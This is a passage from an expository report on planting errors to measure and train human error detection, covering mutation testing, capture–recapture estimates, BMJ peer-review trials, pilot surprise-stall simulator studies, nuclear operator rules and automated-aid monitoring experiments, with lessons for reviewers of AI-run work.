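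*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumptions behind Mills's method on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers produced 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version typically ran before it failed. Some planted errors soon caused a failure, while others stayed hidden for a long time. The natural errors varied in the same way, which supports the assumption that planted and natural errors are about equally hard to find.

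Two other assumptions failed. Errors of the same type were not equally hard to find, so a team can't make planted errors as hard to find as natural ones just by planting the types its programmers make. Planting an error also occasionally corrected a natural one, which changed the number of natural errors being estimated.

How long a program runs before an error shows up is also a poor guide to whether a reader will notice the error. An error that affects only one input in a million can escape testing for years, but a reader might spot it at once because the line looks wrong.

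Planting errors by hand takes a lot of work, but software can do it automatically. In 1978, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward described a method now called mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program and a team checks whether the tests detect them. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, course notes from Simon Fraser University, illustrates this with a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a quotient q to 0 and a remainder r to x. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q.

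Each altered copy, or mutant, contains one change. One mutant starts q at 1, another sets r to y instead of x, and a third subtracts 1 from q instead of adding it. A test that divides 7 by 2 should give 3 with a remainder of 1, and all three mutants fail it. Dividing 2 by 2 is a weaker test because x and y are equal, so the second mutant gets the right answer.

If any test fails on a mutant, the tests have "killed" it. According to the notes from Simon Fraser University, the share of mutants killed measures how thorough the tests are. Some mutants can't be killed because the change doesn't affect the program's output. For example, a program that returns the larger of two numbers gives the same answer whether it checks for "greater than" or "greater than or equal to". Someone has to recognise such mutants and leave them out of the count, or the score will be too low.

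Such small changes can stand in for real errors if two assumptions are right. The first is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so a typical error is a small departure from the right code. The second, called the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch most complicated ones.

Andrews (2005) compared mutants with real errors in programs that had large collections of tests. The tests caught both at similar rates, but errors planted by hand seemed harder to catch than real ones. If the same is true of human reviewers, a team that plants errors by hand will overestimate how many natural ones remain, as in the first row of the table. However, such a comparison can include only the real errors that someone has found. The errors that nobody has found, which Mills's method is meant to count, are probably harder to catch on average.

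During code review, Google's system shows programmers some of the mutants that their tests failed to detect, so they can add a better test before the change goes in. Each surviving mutant points to a specific gap in the tests, and this use doesn't require estimating the total number of defects. But it evaluates the tests and not the human reviewer, who knows that the mutant is artificial and does not have to find it.

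### Two inspectors and no planted errors

A team can avoid planting errors altogether by having two people inspect the same program independently. The Polytechnic Institute's report credits this version to M. Hyman. The errors that the first inspector finds serve as the marked fish, and the team counts how many of them the second inspector also finds. Biologists call the method capture–recapture:

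all errors ≈ errors the first inspector found × errors the second inspector found ÷ errors both found

Suppose the first inspector finds 20 errors, the second finds 25, and 5 errors are on both lists. The second inspector found a quarter of the first one's errors, so the 25 are probably about a quarter of all the errors, which makes the total about 100. Together the inspectors found 40 different errors, so about 60 remain to be found.

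The result depends heavily on a small count. As *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* points out, no estimate between 100 and 125 is possible with these lists, because the overlap has to be a whole number. With 4 errors in common the estimate is 125, and with 6 it is 83. With none in common, the formula requires dividing by zero. The report also gives a modified version that avoids this:

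all errors ≈ (first count + 1) × (second count + 1) ÷ (errors both found + 1) − 1

For an overlap of 5, this gives 90 instead of 100. The report also examines averaging estimates from several pairs of inspections, which reduces the effect of luck.

Averaging doesn't help if both inspectors tend to find the same easy errors. A program might have 30 easy errors, each of which an inspector has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 20% chance. On average, each inspector finds 24 easy errors and 4 hard ones. About 20 errors are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives 28 × 28 ÷ 20, or about 39 errors. The inspectors find 36 different errors between them, so the team would think about 3 remained, when the true number is 14.

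Inspectors who work in very different ways can instead make the estimate too high, because their lists overlap little. This happens if one mostly finds calculation errors and the other mostly finds errors in how parts of the program pass data to each other. Such a pair may still be the better choice because together they find more errors, so a team that wants both a thorough inspection and a good estimate has to compromise.

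An advantage of capture–recapture over Mills's method is that it uses only natural errors, so nobody has to invent realistic ones, hide them or remember to remove them. But it needs two full inspections, and a team can learn little from it about errors that both inspectors are nearly certain to miss, whereas a person who plants errors can choose to include that kind.

### How many errors programmers find

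In the best-known controlled experiment on finding errors in code, people found about half of them. Basili and Selby gave short programs to 42 students and 32 professional programmers (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985; journal article 1987). The professionals, from NASA and one of its contractors, had ten years' experience on average.

The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 errors. The original programmers had made all the errors in two of them. Those in a database program had been corrected during its development, and the researchers put them back. The other two programs contained both natural and planted errors.

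Everyone used three methods, each on a different program:

- In *code reading*, people worked out what each small piece of the code did, combined the pieces until they could describe the whole program, and compared that description with the specification. They never ran the program.
- In *functional testing*, people ran the program on inputs chosen from the specification, without seeing the code.
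- In *structural testing*, people saw the code and chose inputs that would run every statement in it. They got the specification only afterwards, to check the output.

Professionals found an average of 5.1 errors per program by reading, 4.5 by functional testing and 3.3 by structural testing. Reading was also the fastest method, at 3.3 errors an hour compared with about 1.8 for the others. It did best even though these professionals mostly used functional testing in their jobs and the programs had no comments to help a reader. But among students, one group found about as many errors by reading as by functional testing, and another showed no reliable difference between any of the methods.

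Earlier experiments found little difference between reading and testing, but their readers had no set procedure to follow. The procedure may therefore have mattered more than the choice of reading over testing, although the later experiment had no unguided readers for comparison.

The program made a bigger difference than the method. The table shows the professionals' results, with shares calculated from the averages.

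| Program | Errors in the program | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-processing routines | 7 | 5.2 | 75% |
| Text formatter | 9 | 4.2 | 47% |
| Bibliography database | 12 | 3.4 | 28% |

In the list routines, for example, one error made the program report that a list was one item shorter than it was. In the database, one error was a missing check for whether two records had the same key. The errors in both programs had occurred naturally, so natural errors alone can differ this much in difficulty.

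That can make Mills's method underestimate how many errors remain. Suppose a team plants errors in the database program that are as easy to find as those in the list routines. Reviewers find 75% of the planted errors and 3.4 of the 12 natural ones. The team then estimates that the program had between 4 and 5 natural errors and that about one remains, when nearly nine actually remain.

The missing key check is also an example of an omission, where the programmer forgot something. Omissions made up ten of the 34 errors, but they are easy to leave out when planting errors. Many mutation tools mainly change existing code, so a team that relied on them might never test whether its reviewers notice missing code. Nearly half of the people who used structural testing found no omissions in a program, which makes sense because running every statement can't reveal one that nobody wrote.

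Even when functional or structural testers ran a program and an error affected the output, they noticed the error only 70% of the time. An organisation that wants to know why reviewers miss errors should record what they looked at or ran as well as what they reported. Reviewers need better test inputs if they never saw the faulty output, and a clearer idea of what the output should be if they saw it and accepted it.

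People who spent longer on a program did not find more errors. Years of professional experience correlated weakly (0.22) with the number of errors found, but individuals differed far more than that would suggest, with some finding every error in a program and others finding none.

After each session, the professionals estimated what share of the errors they had found. The average estimate was 75%, but the true figure was 50%. Their *calibration*, the match between how well reviewers think they did and how well they actually did, was poor. After code reading, those who thought they had done better usually had, with a correlation of 0.79. After functional testing, there was no correlation. A team might therefore use a reader's doubts to decide which code needs a second look, but it should not accept "I found most of them" as evidence that few errors remain.

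The experiment measured individuals working alone on short programs they had not written. A modern code reviewer usually sees a change to a familiar system, with its author's explanation and automated test results. A team should therefore not expect the 50% figure to hold for its own reviewers. The comparisons are more useful, especially the evidence that the same people can find three-quarters of the errors in one program and barely a quarter in another.

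### How many errors journal reviewers find

A scientific manuscript can't be run like a program, so reviewers must judge from the text whether the research supports its conclusions. Journals have tested how well reviewers do this by sending them manuscripts with planted errors. In one test with a fictitious manuscript, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

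The largest such project took place at the medical journal BMJ. Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published papers about randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). About 600 of the journal's reviewers agreed to take part. On the first paper they found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a second analysis of the same project, reported averages of 2.71 and 3.0 for the other two papers.

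Reviewers most often noticed that patients were assigned to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will catch most major errors.

Reviewers may notice errors that they leave out of their reports. Richard Smith, then editor of the BMJ, wrote about an earlier test in which he put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One of those reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that she had listed three fatal flaws, explained that the paper was unlikely ever to be publishable, and offered to say more if the editors wanted it. Her review was useful to an editor, but the test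 would have scored it as three out of eight.

Smith answered in Times Higher Education that she had no evidence that many others had done the same. The later project gives him some support, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who recommended it, even though they had no obvious reason to stop early. Early stopping therefore can't explain all the misses, although it may have lowered the scores of some of the best reviewers. An organisation can avoid the ambiguity by telling reviewers to list every error they notice, or by planting only one serious error in each item.

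Other features of the BMJ project make its results hard to apply to ordinary reviewing. Reviewers knew that the manuscripts were part of a study, were not paid by the journal, and worked on topics outside their specialties. Some found the original papers while searching the literature. A few of them then assumed that the work was sound, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. Reviewers who dropped out after the first manuscript had found fewer major errors in it (2.11) than those who continued (2.67), which probably made the later averages a little too high.

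Evidence about natural errors suggests that the low scores are at least plausible. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Leaving out details of a method is different from using a bad method, so the similarity between a fifth and 29% may be a coincidence. But the comparison gives no reason to think that reviewers miss planted errors only because the errors are artificial.

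The project also suggests how many errors an organisation needs to compare reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the number of major errors each reviewer found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers were equally able and all nine errors equally hard, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.4. A standard formula converts this difference into a reliability of roughly 0.55. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 30 errors, or between three and four such manuscripts.

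That reliability of 0.55 looks much better than TIP's, which was only 0.20 with ten fictional items at the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied. Journal reviewers scored far below 100%, which leaves more room for differences between them. But part of the 0.55 may reflect how much effort a reviewer put into that one manuscript, or whether they stopped after three fatal flaws, rather than how well they review in general. Correlating the same reviewers' scores across the three manuscripts would be a better measure, because it would count only the differences that persist from one manuscript to another.

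These scores also leave out false alarms. Journals could count unfounded criticisms, but experts would have to agree on which ones are unfounded, and many criticisms of a real paper are debatable. Including sound manuscripts would help for the same reason that harmless bags would help at airports. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests AI reviewers with 713 examples of errors planted in papers. Such tests have a related problem, because a paper may also contain natural errors that nobody has recorded.

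### Does training help?

The BMJ project was a randomised trial of training. After the first manuscript, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to evaluate a randomised trial. A second group received similar material, including exercises and a CD-ROM, by post to study alone. The control group got no training. Everyone received a second manuscript two to three months after the training and a third about six months later.

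| | Control group | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, second manuscript | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found, third manuscript | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Recommended rejecting the second manuscript | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second manuscript, reviewers who had studied alone found one more major error on average than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and those who had attended the workshop found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). That is a sizeable improvement on a score of 2.13, but trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds of the major errors. They spent about as long on their reviews as the control group.

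By the third manuscript, the differences had shrunk to 0.66 and 0.47 and were no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the first scores and the number of comparisons. The trained reviewers' average scores rose slightly, but the control group's rose more, so the smaller gap does not show that the trained reviewers forgot what they had learned. The third manuscript may have been easier, or the control group may have learned from practice. Both trained groups were still ahead, so the trial is consistent with either a small lasting benefit or none.

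The trial can't show whether training made reviewers better at recognising errors or just more critical. Trained reviewers reported more errors and recommended rejection more often, but this could also happen if they had only become more willing to call something an error. Every manuscript in the trial deserved rejection, so recommending rejection was never a mistake. Schroter and colleagues could have included a few sound manuscripts to check whether trained reviewers rejected more of those as well.

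Schroter and colleagues did not recommend the training they had tested. On the second manuscript, editors rated the self-study group's reviews 0.29 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to a journal. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews, though results varied a lot between trials. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

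The BMJ project used planted errors to measure the effect of a course, whereas TIP uses them as the training itself, so these results don't directly test planted errors as practice. The closest evidence comes from the control group, who reviewed manuscripts with planted errors but took no course. Over many months they reviewed three manuscripts containing 27 major errors in total, and found an average of about 2.6 in the first, 2.1 in the second and 2.7 in the third. This gives no sign that exposure to planted errors alone improves detection, although differences in difficulty between the manuscripts could hide a small gain.

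The kind of feedback may matter too. In some of the trials pooled in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, journals sent reviewers the editor's rating of their work. Reviewers can learn from a low rating that an editor was dissatisfied, but not that they overlooked biased randomisation in the methods section. Editors who plant errors can tell reviewers exactly which ones they missed. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes longer courses and suggests using test manuscripts to measure how accurately reviewers identify problems.

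A better trial would send reviewers a short flawed extract every few weeks and, immediately after each review, tell half of them which errors they had missed. It would then test everyone on new manuscripts. Some would be sound, to check whether reviewers had merely become harsher. The rest would contain some kinds of error from the extracts and some new kinds, to check whether the benefit was as narrow as it was in Becker and colleagues' letter searches.

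## Rehearsing rare failures: simulator training for pilots and nuclear operators

Journals have used planted errors mostly to test reviewers, but airlines and nuclear plants have trained staff on staged failures for decades because they almost never encounter real ones. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* reports about 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights in recent years. Pilots therefore practise handling stalls, engine failures and faulty instruments in a simulator.

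Rehearsing rare failures in a simulator helps, but pilots handle an emergency much better when it looks the way it did in training. Varied and unpredictable practice prepares them better for new situations, though perhaps only for those that involve the principles they practised. Experiments with people who supervise an automated system have found similar limits.

### Staging a failure

To stage a failure, an instructor must choose which flight it will interrupt, when it will begin, and what the pilot will know beforehand. Afterwards the instructor scores the response and discusses it with the pilot. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) planned these steps with unusual care in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, because they wanted to stage the same emergency twice for each of 20 airline pilots, once with a warning and once as a surprise.

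The emergency was a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to push the nose down to recover. The pilots first practised on eight upsets, in which the aircraft was stalling or was pitched or tilted far beyond normal flight, and an instructor gave them feedback. A gauge showed the angle of the wings to the air in the earlier exercises, but the researchers removed it for the last one, which the pilots repeated until they got it right.

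In the test, the pilots flew straight and level towards a landmark. The simulator then produced a strong tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. It also adjusted the trim, a setting that helps hold the nose at a chosen angle, so that the nose tended to rise. None of the pilots noticed the change in trim.

Before the announced stall, the researchers told pilots that something would stall the aircraft at the landmark and that they should recover. Before the surprise stall, the researchers misled the pilots by telling them that the second half of the session would be about illusions of movement, then asking them to climb at the landmark and pay attention to what they felt. This stall came about five seconds before the landmark. Just as it began, the researchers asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so they looked away from their instruments.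 The usual stall warning, a shaking control column, worked both times, so the researchers withheld only the knowledge that a stall was coming.

A computer script then checked each pilot's recorded actions against four criteria based on the FAA's recovery procedure. In the last column, an effect size of 0.5 is conventionally considered medium and 0.8 large.

| What the pilot should do | Pilots who did it, announced stall | Pilots who did it, surprise stall | Effect size |
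|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before steering | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Push the nose down before correcting a tilt | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
| Push down enough to stop the stall warning without setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help keep the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when surprised, six met the same number, and none met more. When surprised, the pilots also took 4.1 seconds to react instead of 2.0, though looking away from the instruments must explain part of that delay. The experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from that of distraction. But real emergencies also begin while pilots are looking at something else, and several pilots called the distraction realistic.

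All 20 pilots recovered safely both times, so an instructor who recorded only whether the aircraft recovered would have seen no difference between the two conditions. But the script showed that most pilots had left out steps. Many did so even in the announced stall, so the practice had not made them fully proficient. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough training might make pilots resistant to surprise.

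*Debriefing*, the discussion after the exercise, can reveal why a pilot went wrong. *The Effect of Expertise during Simulated Flight Emergencies on the Autonomic Response* calls it a crucial part of learning because it gets trainees to reflect and shows how they think about problems. After the surprise stall, one pilot explained that he had formed a different "mental image" of the coming task and had to switch. The simulator's recording could show that a pilot responded late, but not that he was still expecting a different exercise.

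### Learning the exercise instead of the failure

Even experienced pilots can have trouble with emergencies they regularly practise. The NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency unfolded as it did in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

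Landman and colleagues note that pilots in this experiment, which Casner and his co-authors published in 2013, also took longer to respond to an unexpected event. They add that Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the trouble came from surprise and how much from the unfamiliar form of the emergency.

A perfect score in a familiar drill can be misleading. To handle a real emergency, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail can prepare the response in advance, so the drill tests only whether they can carry it out. Geven likewise said that people have to learn to recognise emergencies in their many forms, and that standard drills give them no chance to do so.

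Pilots can also learn clues that exist only in the simulator. If the engine always fails just after take-off, or always after the same exercise, a pilot can get ready without looking at the instruments. These clues resemble the artifacts in airport X-ray images, because they let the pilot recognise the test instead of the failure. Even a well-disguised failure is easy to anticipate if every session contains one. Instructors can include some flights where nothing goes wrong, which makes failures harder to anticipate and shows whether pilots react to faults that aren't there.

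An exercise may even teach a harmful habit. In another Dutch experiment, 20 airline pilots practised stalls by flying into the stall themselves and continuing past the alarms before recovering. Another 20 started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed. In a later surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less forcefully and felt more time pressure. They may have learned to treat the alarms as a stage in the exercise rather than as a reason to act.

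### Unpredictable practice

In 2018 some of the same Dutch researchers tested whether less predictable practice would help. They gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Each pilot practised 14 short flights with an engine or rudder failure.

Ten pilots had predictable practice. Before each new exercise, the researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, and the pilots finished all exercises of one type before starting the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail, and got the explanation after their first attempt. They alternated between types of exercise, and the timing and side of the failures varied, as did the wind.

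The test combined these failures in a new way. The right engine slowly lost power during take-off, the left engine briefly faltered, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had to fly a circuit and land on a short runway at a different airport. When one engine is weak, the stronger one turns and tilts the aircraft, and the pilot has to counteract this with the controls. But the controls become less effective as the aircraft slows, so adding power during the landing can make it roll out of control. The pilots had learned through practice to handle uneven engine power, but nobody had shown them how to land with it.

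| | Unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine on slowing to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Share of the last part of the flight with the engines set unequally to steady the aircraft | 46% | 18% |

Four of the pilots whose practice had been predictable lost control in the air. The difference in engine power corresponds to an effect size of about 1.3. With ten pilots in each group, the true rates of successful landing are uncertain, but the 95% intervals don't overlap (6% to 51% for the pilots with predictable practice and 60% to 98% for the others).

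During practice, the pilots in the unpredictable group took longer to name some of the failures because they had to work out what was wrong. A training department that compared the two methods by practice scores could therefore choose the worse one, so it has to test people afterwards on something they haven't rehearsed.

The researchers also tested all the pilots on a surprise unrelated to engines or rudders, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to show a speed that was too low. Pilots who had practised unpredictably identified the problem after 118 seconds on average and the others after 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no good evidence that unpredictable practice made pilots better at handling surprises in general. It did help them apply what they had practised to a new combination of problems. That benefit is still broader than the one in Becker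 and colleagues' letter searches, where students improved only at finding letters that the researchers often planted.

The pilots took the test soon after practising, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for months. The researchers also changed several things at once. The benefit could have come from the lack of warning, the varied details or the mixed order, so an organisation that copied only one of these might gain less.

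### A procedure for the moment of surprise

Instructors could also teach pilots how to handle the surprise itself. Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, distinguish surprise from startle. Startle is an automatic bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expects and what they perceive. A slowly drifting instrument can surprise a pilot without startling them. In one US collection of incident reports, 902 reports from 1994 to 2013 involved surprise and 134 involved startle. Surprise is also more relevant to people who review documents or code, who have little reason to be startled.

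An early study for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, tested a short procedure to help pilots calm down before solving a problem. Pilots rated it 8.3 out of 10 on average. But Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) write in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* that the study could not show whether the procedure improved decisions, because the pilots' task was to carry it out properly.

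They therefore tested their own procedure, called COOL, on 24 airline pilots. The pilot calms down with a deep breath, observes the situation by reading out the basic instruments, outlines what might be wrong, and leads by making a plan and following it. Twelve pilots learned the procedure and practised emergencies with it, while the other twelve practised the same emergencies without it. All 24 then faced four new events: a wing flap that stuck, cargo that slid to the tail, a false stall warning after a bird strike, and an unreliable airspeed indicator.

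| Average share of criteria met | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The pilots with the procedure made better decisions, such as keeping more distance from the runway to allow time for a difficult landing. They were no better at working out what had happened, and nobody in either group realised that the cargo had moved.

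But the procedure also distracted some pilots from flying. When the cargo slid back, the nose rose sharply and they had to push it down at once. Voice recordings survived for eight of the pilots who had the procedure and got into a dangerous position. Five of the eight began reading out instruments before they had the aircraft under control, although the researchers had told them that flying came first. The pilots may have been unusually keen to use a procedure they knew was being tested, but their behaviour suggests that people need to practise when to start a checklist as well as how to complete it.

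### What airline rules now ask for

In 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed in New York State after the crew responded to an unexpected stall by pulling the nose up. An FAA presentation links this accident to a US law that required the agency to act on investigators' recommendations about training. The agency then issued a new regulation, followed by guidance on stalls and upset recovery. Rosenkrans (2013) described airlines that had voluntarily introduced upset training before the new standards, and pilots at some of these airlines praised the training highly. In 2015, the US and European regulators recommended that this training include surprise.

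Regulators have also encouraged *evidence-based training*, in which airlines use data from accidents, flights and earlier training to choose what pilots should practise. Instructors assess general abilities, such as decision-making, instead of only checking off a fixed list of manoeuvres. The International Civil Aviation Organization's 2013 manual on the method advises varying the type and timing of events. According to a review for the UK CAA, the British aviation regulator, the reason for this approach is that no airline can train pilots for every possible event in a modern cockpit. The review also warns that nobody knows how widely airlines use the most advanced methods.

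Unpredictable scenarios make it harder to test pilots fairly. Official checks use standard scenarios so that every pilot faces the same task, but pilots learn what those scenarios are. An airline can keep a standard check for comparing pilots and make the rest of its training unpredictable.

Simulator sessions do not replace regular flying. US airline pilots need at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*). But a pilot could meet this requirement even if the autopilot did most of the flying between take-off and landing. The FAA began encouraging more manual flying in 2013. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

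### Shifts and simulators for reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets separate requirements for regular work and for practising emergencies. Gan and Gan summarise the two main rules, sections 55.53 and 55.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Under section 55.53, a licensed reactor operator stays on active status by working at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. Someone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised operator duties before working independently again. This rule matters most for licensed staff who have moved to other jobs, such as management or training, and return to the control room only occasionally.

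An operator can work every one of those shifts without seeing an emergency. The requalification programme under section 55.59 therefore includes yearly practice of specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Each operator must also pass an operating test every year. The shifts keep operators familiar with the normal plant, and the simulator gives them experience of failures. Together, the two rules address much of Bainbridge's concern that people who only watch an automated plant will lose the skills they need to take over.

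Because the rule specifies the events in advance, operators know what kinds of emergency they will practise. They can handle those very well and still have trouble when a failure looks different, as the 747 pilots did. The rule ensures that training covers every important emergency, but instructors still have to vary how each one begins and which instruments reveal it.

A yearly test also contains too few emergencies to measure a crew's skill precisely, the same problem that arises when only a few errors are planted. A crew that would mishandle one emergency in four would still handle both emergencies in a two-emergency test correctly 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). A pass is therefore evidence against gross incompetence, but little more. Examiners can get more information from each scenario by looking at individual steps as well as the outcome, as the Dutch researchers did with the stall.

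### Practising with an automated aid that fails

Reviewers of AI-run experiments often rely on automated monitors to point out problems, so they are more like an operator with an automated assistant than a pilot whose engine stops. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied whether people supervise such an assistant better after seeing it fail.

Twenty-four engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft, and the analysis covered 23 of them. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the cause and suggested a repair. Students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and other readings, each of which stayed visible for only ten seconds. They also had two smaller tasks to do, so checking took attention away from other work.

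The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. In training, half of them then saw it miss 2 of 10 faults, and the researchers made sure they noticed. The others trained with an aid that made no mistakes. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Saw the aid miss faults in training | Only heard a warning |
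|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute just before a fault, while the aid reported no problem | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone did little, since four out of five students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the aid missed. After that, they did almost as well as the others. People seem to learn quickly from seeing an aid miss something, so it is better if the first miss they see is a planted one. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small. The 18% is probably 2 people out of 11, and the 80% is probably 8 out of 10.

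Training on missed faults did not protect students from the false diagnosis. They had learned to keep watching while the aid was silent, but not to doubt its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same Berlin group, also with 24 participants, people who saw false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. Drills for reviewers should therefore include both errors that an automated monitor misses and wrong explanations that it gives, because practice with one may not prepare reviewers for the other.

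People can also check more without detecting more errors. In a similar task reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 18 students followed the aid's first false diagnosis. Eleven of them had looked at every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Students who discovered the mistake had spent much longer than usual on readings that contradicted the aid, whereas those who followed the aid had spent no longer than before. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of them looked without taking in what they saw.

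An organisation that counts how many files a reviewer opened could therefore mistake a routine for real checking. In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues used a better method. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, they stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and how those readings compared. This allowed them to distinguish three reasons for following a wrong diagnosis:

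- The student had not checked all the necessary readings.
- The student had checked them but could not report what they showed.
- The student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and trusted the aid anyway.

All three seem to occur, and they need different remedies. Someone who skipped a reading may need more time or a checklist. Someone who looked without noticing could write down the expected value before opening the reading, which makes a mismatch harder to overlook. Someone who noticed the contradiction and dismissed it needs to learn how often the aid is wrong. An organiser can ask the same questions in the debriefing after a planted error, as long as they ask before revealing the answer.

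Manzey and colleagues also found that seeing the aid fail affects people more strongly than seeing it work, so a few planted failures in drills might offset a long run of correct results. But the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that practice alone does not stop people from monitoring automation too little, and that neither training nor instructions prevent them from following its bad advice. Both problems affect experts too. The Berlin experiments are compatible with this if training reduces particular kinds of mistake without preventing them all, as the 18% who still overlooked faults suggest.

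### How long the gains last

These experiments provide little evidence about how long any benefit lasts. Landman and colleagues trained pilots in the COOL procedure and tested them immediately afterwards. The Berlin students who had seen the aid miss faults kept checking more often throughout the first nine faults of the test, despite the long run of correct results. But the test lasted only 100 minutes, and nobody knows whether they would have checked as often a month later.

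Research on other skills suggests that the mental part of a task needs more frequent practice than the physical part. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review which found that unused skills fade faster in tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Casner and colleagues, reports something similar for pilots who routinely fly with automation. They remained reasonably good at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft, but whether they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flight may depend on how actively they supervised the automation. People whose whole job is to recognise errors may therefore need refreshers more often than people who mainly carry out a procedure.

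Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. The study was observational, so pilots who fly more by hand may have been better at it to begin with.

In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 pilots reported that training helped them notice when they had lost their sense of the aircraft's position or movement. However, their formal training came years apart, while many of them became disoriented in real flights every few days or months. These real episodes may have maintained the skill. Reviewers who almost never encounter a serious error would not get this practice.

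The intervals in the rules for pilots and nuclear operators, such as 90 days for take-offs and a year for reactor tests, are a weak guide for other work. An organisation can find a better interval by training a group of reviewers together, then testing a randomly chosen third of them after one month, another third after three months and the rest after a year. It should test each person only once, because a first test would also refresh their skills. The errors in the test should look different from those in training.

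## Testing a whole response: faults injected into running systems

Pilots rehearse failures in simulators for safety, but some software companies deliberately cause failures in the systems their customers are using. They do this to test whether the software keeps working and, if it doesn't, whether staff can handle the problem. A programme of planted errors can use the methods their engineers have developed to limit the damage. There is much less evidence that such exercises make people better at handling real failures.

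### Chaos engineering at Netflix

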